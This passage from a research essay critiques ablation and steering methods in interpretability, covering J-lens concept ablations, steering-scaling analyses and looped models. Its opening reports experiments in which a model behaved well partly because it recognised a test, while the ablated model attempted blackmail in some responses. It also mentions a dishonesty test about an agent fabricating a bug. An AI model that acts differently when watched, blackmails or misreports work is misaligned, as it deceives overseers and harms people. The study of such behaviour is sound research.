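Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Neel Nanda offers a simpler explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. The ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words like "fake". Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a model that hasn't written that the situation is a test may reason as if the situation were real, even if the model still represents it as a test.

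Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because the intact model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of its 180 responses didn't mention one. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated model's rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts in those 52 responses, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But all the responses came from six prompts, and the ones that didn't mention a test may have come mainly from prompts that rarely lead to blackmail.

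A more direct check would leave the activations unchanged and block the model from outputting the 28 tokens. Nanda suspects that blocking them would be enough to make the model mention testing much less often. If it also led to as much blackmail as the ablation did, the missing words would explain the result.

A difference of differences doesn't solve this problem. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. The training also made it more honest when nobody interrupted. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25.

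The difference of differences is 0.15, so the ablation doesn't simply make every model less honest on this task. But the trained model may also use more of these words when it admits to a fabrication. Losing the words would then affect only the trained model and produce the same result as losing the concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues' broad ablation spared the intact model's ten most likely output tokens. This rule protects the word the model is about to output, but not a word ranked eleventh or one the model would output several tokens later. It also suits broad ablations better than single-concept ones. If the goal is to remove "dog" and "dog" is among those ten tokens, the rule leaves it in place.

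### Answers that don't contain the word

For a single concept, the better solution is to ask questions whose answers never use the concept's name. Two earlier examples did this. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed an answer that was a number of legs, and swapping line widths changed an answer that was the first letter of a number.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a decision. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had it reply with a single letter. After a happy outcome, the J-lens readout contained "repeat" and the model chose A. After a sad one, the readout contained "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed both choices. Making the model more or less likely to say "repeat" or "switch" can't explain this, since neither word could appear in the answer.

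Even when the answer doesn't contain the concept's word, the result can mislead if the direction for the concept overlaps with the direction for the answer. Nanda suggests that a model might represent "Paris" roughly as "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Removing "France" would then weaken "Paris" directly, without interrupting any chain of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence against this in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But when Nanda and two collaborators repeated the test on two-step questions in Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks this happened because their questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris.

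Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a format that avoids both problems, though they injected concepts instead of ablating them. They injected one of nine concepts, such as death, programming or cats, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection, showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They repeated each trial with five orderings of the list, which changed the number for "death", so the injected direction couldn't contain the correct number.

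The researchers measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer. It is 0 bits if the answers are unrelated to the concept and log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits if they always identify it. The best of 24 prompt versions reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these answers from a layer near the end of the network because the signal weakened in the last few layers.

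Mutual information can also be high when a model makes consistent mistakes. If the model always answered "love" when the researchers injected "cats", and never otherwise, the score would be as high as if it had correctly answered "cats". The accuracy for each concept is therefore worth reporting too.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the digits don't show whether the model recognised an injection. Some of the injected representation may have persisted, and the model may simply have matched it to the list. This matters less in an ablation study, which tests only whether the model can still use the concept.

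To adapt the format, an experimenter could remove the concept "dog" from the model's activations on a passage about Ben's pet, then ask for the pet's number in a shuffled list of animals. The ablation should cover only the passage. If it also covered the list, the model might fail because it couldn't read the correct option. The choice of what to remove matters too. In Wang and Reid's comparison of three models, discussed below, removing the direction of the answer's own word did more harm than removing the concept in the question.

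### How analysis choices can create a pattern

A specific effect may also depend on how researchers measured it. Wu and colleagues examined an apparent finding that larger models are easier to steer. For each concept, they used the difference in mean activation between sentences about that concept and neutral sentences.

In their simplest analysis, they multiplied this difference by the same number in every model, added it to the activations at a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the lengths of both the difference and the activations varied between models, so the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no consistent relation to model size.

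Wu and colleagues then scaled the added vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length and paired each concept with a control, such as Paris with Tokyo. A concept passed if steering towards it favoured its words over the control's, steering towards the control did the reverse, and steering in random directions favoured neither.

The first experiments used eight concepts in four pairs, a layer two thirds of the way through the network, and a fixed intervention strength. Later experiments used 24 concepts in twelve pairs. The layer and strength were chosen on some of these concepts and tested on the others.

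| Share of concepts passing | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts, fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 concepts, layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The first row could suggest that larger models are harder to steer, the opposite of the original trend. In the second row, steering works at every size. The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The data therefore don't establish a trend, though a moderate one remains possible.

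The two rows differ in both the concepts and the settings, so we can't tell which change mattered more. With eight concepts, a single one changes the pass rate by 12.5 points. The mix of concepts also matters, since the average effect in the 8-billion-parameter model was 20.4 for objects but 7.5 for abstract concepts. The choice of layer probably mattered as well, since every model did best about 80% of the way through its layers.

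Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of three choices (the units, the outcome measure, or the layer and strength) removes the apparent trend, but their comparison doesn't fully support this. They used the improved outcome measure in all four combinations of units (fixed or normalised) and layer and strength (fixed or selected), so the comparison doesn't show the effect of correcting only the units or only the layer and strength. When they corrected only the outcome measure, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which only just includes zero.

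An ablation study involves similar choices, including the layers, the token positions, the number of directions and the outcome measure. Wu and colleagues searched 15 combinations of layer and strength. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real risk would be lower, but choosing the best setting and reporting its score on the same concepts would still exaggerate the effect. Testing the chosen setting on other concepts prevents this. When Wu and colleagues selected single neurons for particular concepts, the gap between the neurons' responses to the concept and to other text was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used for selection, but about 2 on new ones.

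Their matched pairs don't rule out two other explanations. Paris and Tokyo share a category, but "piano" and "dinosaur" don't, so a direction for musical instruments in general could pass the second test. The tests also measure the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", and some of the sentences used to compute the directions contained the concept's name, so a direction that only promotes these words could pass. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving the names out of those sentences and adding tests that don't rely on words.

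Combining effects into one number can also hide a failure. Wu and colleagues ablated Chinese neurons and English neurons separately, and each time subtracted the harm to the other language from the harm to the neurons' own language. The sum of the two differences was positive in all 17 models, which looks like a double dissociation. But the English difference was clearly positive in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese difference was 8.8 and the English one was −4.2, so the positive sum came entirely from the Chinese neurons. The English estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

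### Concepts that return after ablation

A null result means little if the model couldn't do the task. Nanda and collaborators failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments in Qwen3.6-27B. Nanda thinks this may be because the model is less capable or because the team made mistakes. Wang and Reid avoided the problem of model ability in their ablations by testing each model only on questions it had answered correctly.

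The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, and two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, which repeats a block of four layers 16 times. Some ablations removed the direction for either the concept in the question, such as France in a question about its capital, or the answer word. A broader ablation removed the ten J-lens vectors that together best reconstructed each activation. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct.

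| Directions removed | Qwen (36 questions) | Ouro (42) | Huginn (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Answer's word | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Unrelated word (control) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best-fitting vectors | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random tokens' vectors (control) | 97% | 88% | 93% |
| Concept in the question, earlier pass only | – | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best-fitting vectors, earlier pass only | – | 14% | 96% |

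In the two Qwen controls, removing one unrelated word's direction changed none of Qwen's 36 answers, and removing the directions of ten random tokens changed one. The last two rows cover the second of Ouro's four passes and the second-to-last group of passes edited in Huginn.

The narrow ablation alone would have suggested that Ouro didn't need the concept in its second pass. Wang and Reid conclude that later passes can rebuild a single missing direction from what remains, but not a wider set of directions. The result was similar in a version of Ouro trained further in reasoning, where 97% of answers survived the narrow ablation and 11% survived the broad one.

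Their swaps show the recovery more directly. In trials that eventually failed after a swap in the second pass alone, the new concept's answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth pass, it had fallen to 44 and the original answer ranked first again. When they maintained the swap through all the remaining passes, 38% of trials succeeded, compared with 21% when they swapped in the second pass alone.

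The broad ablation is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. The ten vectors it removed could include the one for the answer word, which Gurnee and colleagues' rule would usually have protected. Removing that vector alone left Ouro with 19% of its correct answers and Huginn with none. The random control also wasn't matched to the ablation in how much it removed from the activations. In a separate measurement, the 50 best-fitting J-lens vectors accounted for 4% of the variation in Qwen's activations, 10% in Huginn's and 22% in Ouro's. The broad ablation therefore probably removed much more from Ouro than from Qwen, and more than removing random tokens' vectors would. Repeating the ablation with the answer word's vector left in place, and with a control that removes the same amount, would show how much of the harm came from losing the concept.

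In Huginn, even the broad ablation had almost no effect in the earlier passes. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every pass, so it can recompute what an earlier edit removed. Wang and Reid tested this by swapping in the encoded prompt of a different question partway through. The final answer changed to match the new question in all 30 tests, even when they made the swap after 12 of the 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. A wider ablation therefore may not expose a concept that the model can rebuild from another source.

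Ordinary transformers can also rebuild concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used averages of activations to compute directions for concepts, such as China, that are unspoken steps in two-step questions. They split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination typically explained 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

| Part of the direction swapped | Answers that changed to match |
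|---|---|
| J-lens part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens readings held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-lens readings. Evidently, later layers had used the remainder to write the new concept into the J-lens directions. If an ablation removes only the J-lens vector, later layers could use the remainder to restore the original concept in the same way.

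An experimenter can check whether the model rebuilds a concept after it is ablated in an early layer by recording the concept's J-lens reading in later layers. If the reading returns to its usual level, the model has rebuilt the concept. The experimenter can then ablate it in every later layer too. If performance falls only then, the null result from the early ablation doesn't show that the model can do without the concept.

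### Directions that capture only part of a concept

An ablation can also fail because the direction it removes only partly matches the one the model uses for the concept. As shown earlier, the fraction of the concept removed equals the squared cosine between the two directions. Nanda points out that researchers might compensate by steering against the concept more strongly, but this also amplifies the error in the direction.

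Suppose the activation has a component of 1 along the direction the model uses. The table compares ablation with steering just strong enough to bring that component to zero. The unwanted component is perpendicular to the model's direction and wasn't there before the edit.

| Cosine between the directions | Concept left after ablation | Unwanted component after ablation | Unwanted component after steering |
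|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 4.90 |

Steering removes the rest of the concept with little added error when the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, but at a cosine of 0.2 it adds an error nearly five times as large as the concept it removes. A poor direction can therefore make ablation look harmless and steering look effective, even if the steering mainly damages the model.

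Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found such a difference in Qwen3.6-27B. The model's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". Four of these tokens appeared in the J-lens readout when the model processed ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. The researchers tested whether the model used the tokens to identify the kind of text.

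Ablating the tokens' directions was "largely ineffective", but steering against them made the model miss the context more often. For example, the intact model recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in a selected response the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value instead.

The directions may have captured only part of the representation, so ablation left enough of it for the model to use. Or the model may not have needed the representation, and the steering may have disrupted something else. Nanda considers the steering "decent evidence" of a causal role, but warns that it is always hard to rule out that steering is simply breaking the model.

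The researchers used the strongest steering that left the model coherent, so the model may have been close to breaking down. They also scored only responses that were coherent and on topic, which excluded the most obvious damage but not subtler losses, such as a weaker grasp of double meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt but used only two prompts for each kind of text.

A dose-response curve could help separate these explanations. In h′ = h − λ(h·d)d, a λ above 1 removes more than the whole component along d, so the reading along d becomes negative. If d has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses, the concept falls to 75% of its original strength at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 2 and zero at λ = 4. In that case, the model should get worse at recognizing puns as λ rises, before its general writing gets worse. As a control, the experimenter could steer along an unrelated token's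 direction until general writing gets worse by the same amount. If the model then misses just as many puns, general damage is enough to explain the effect.
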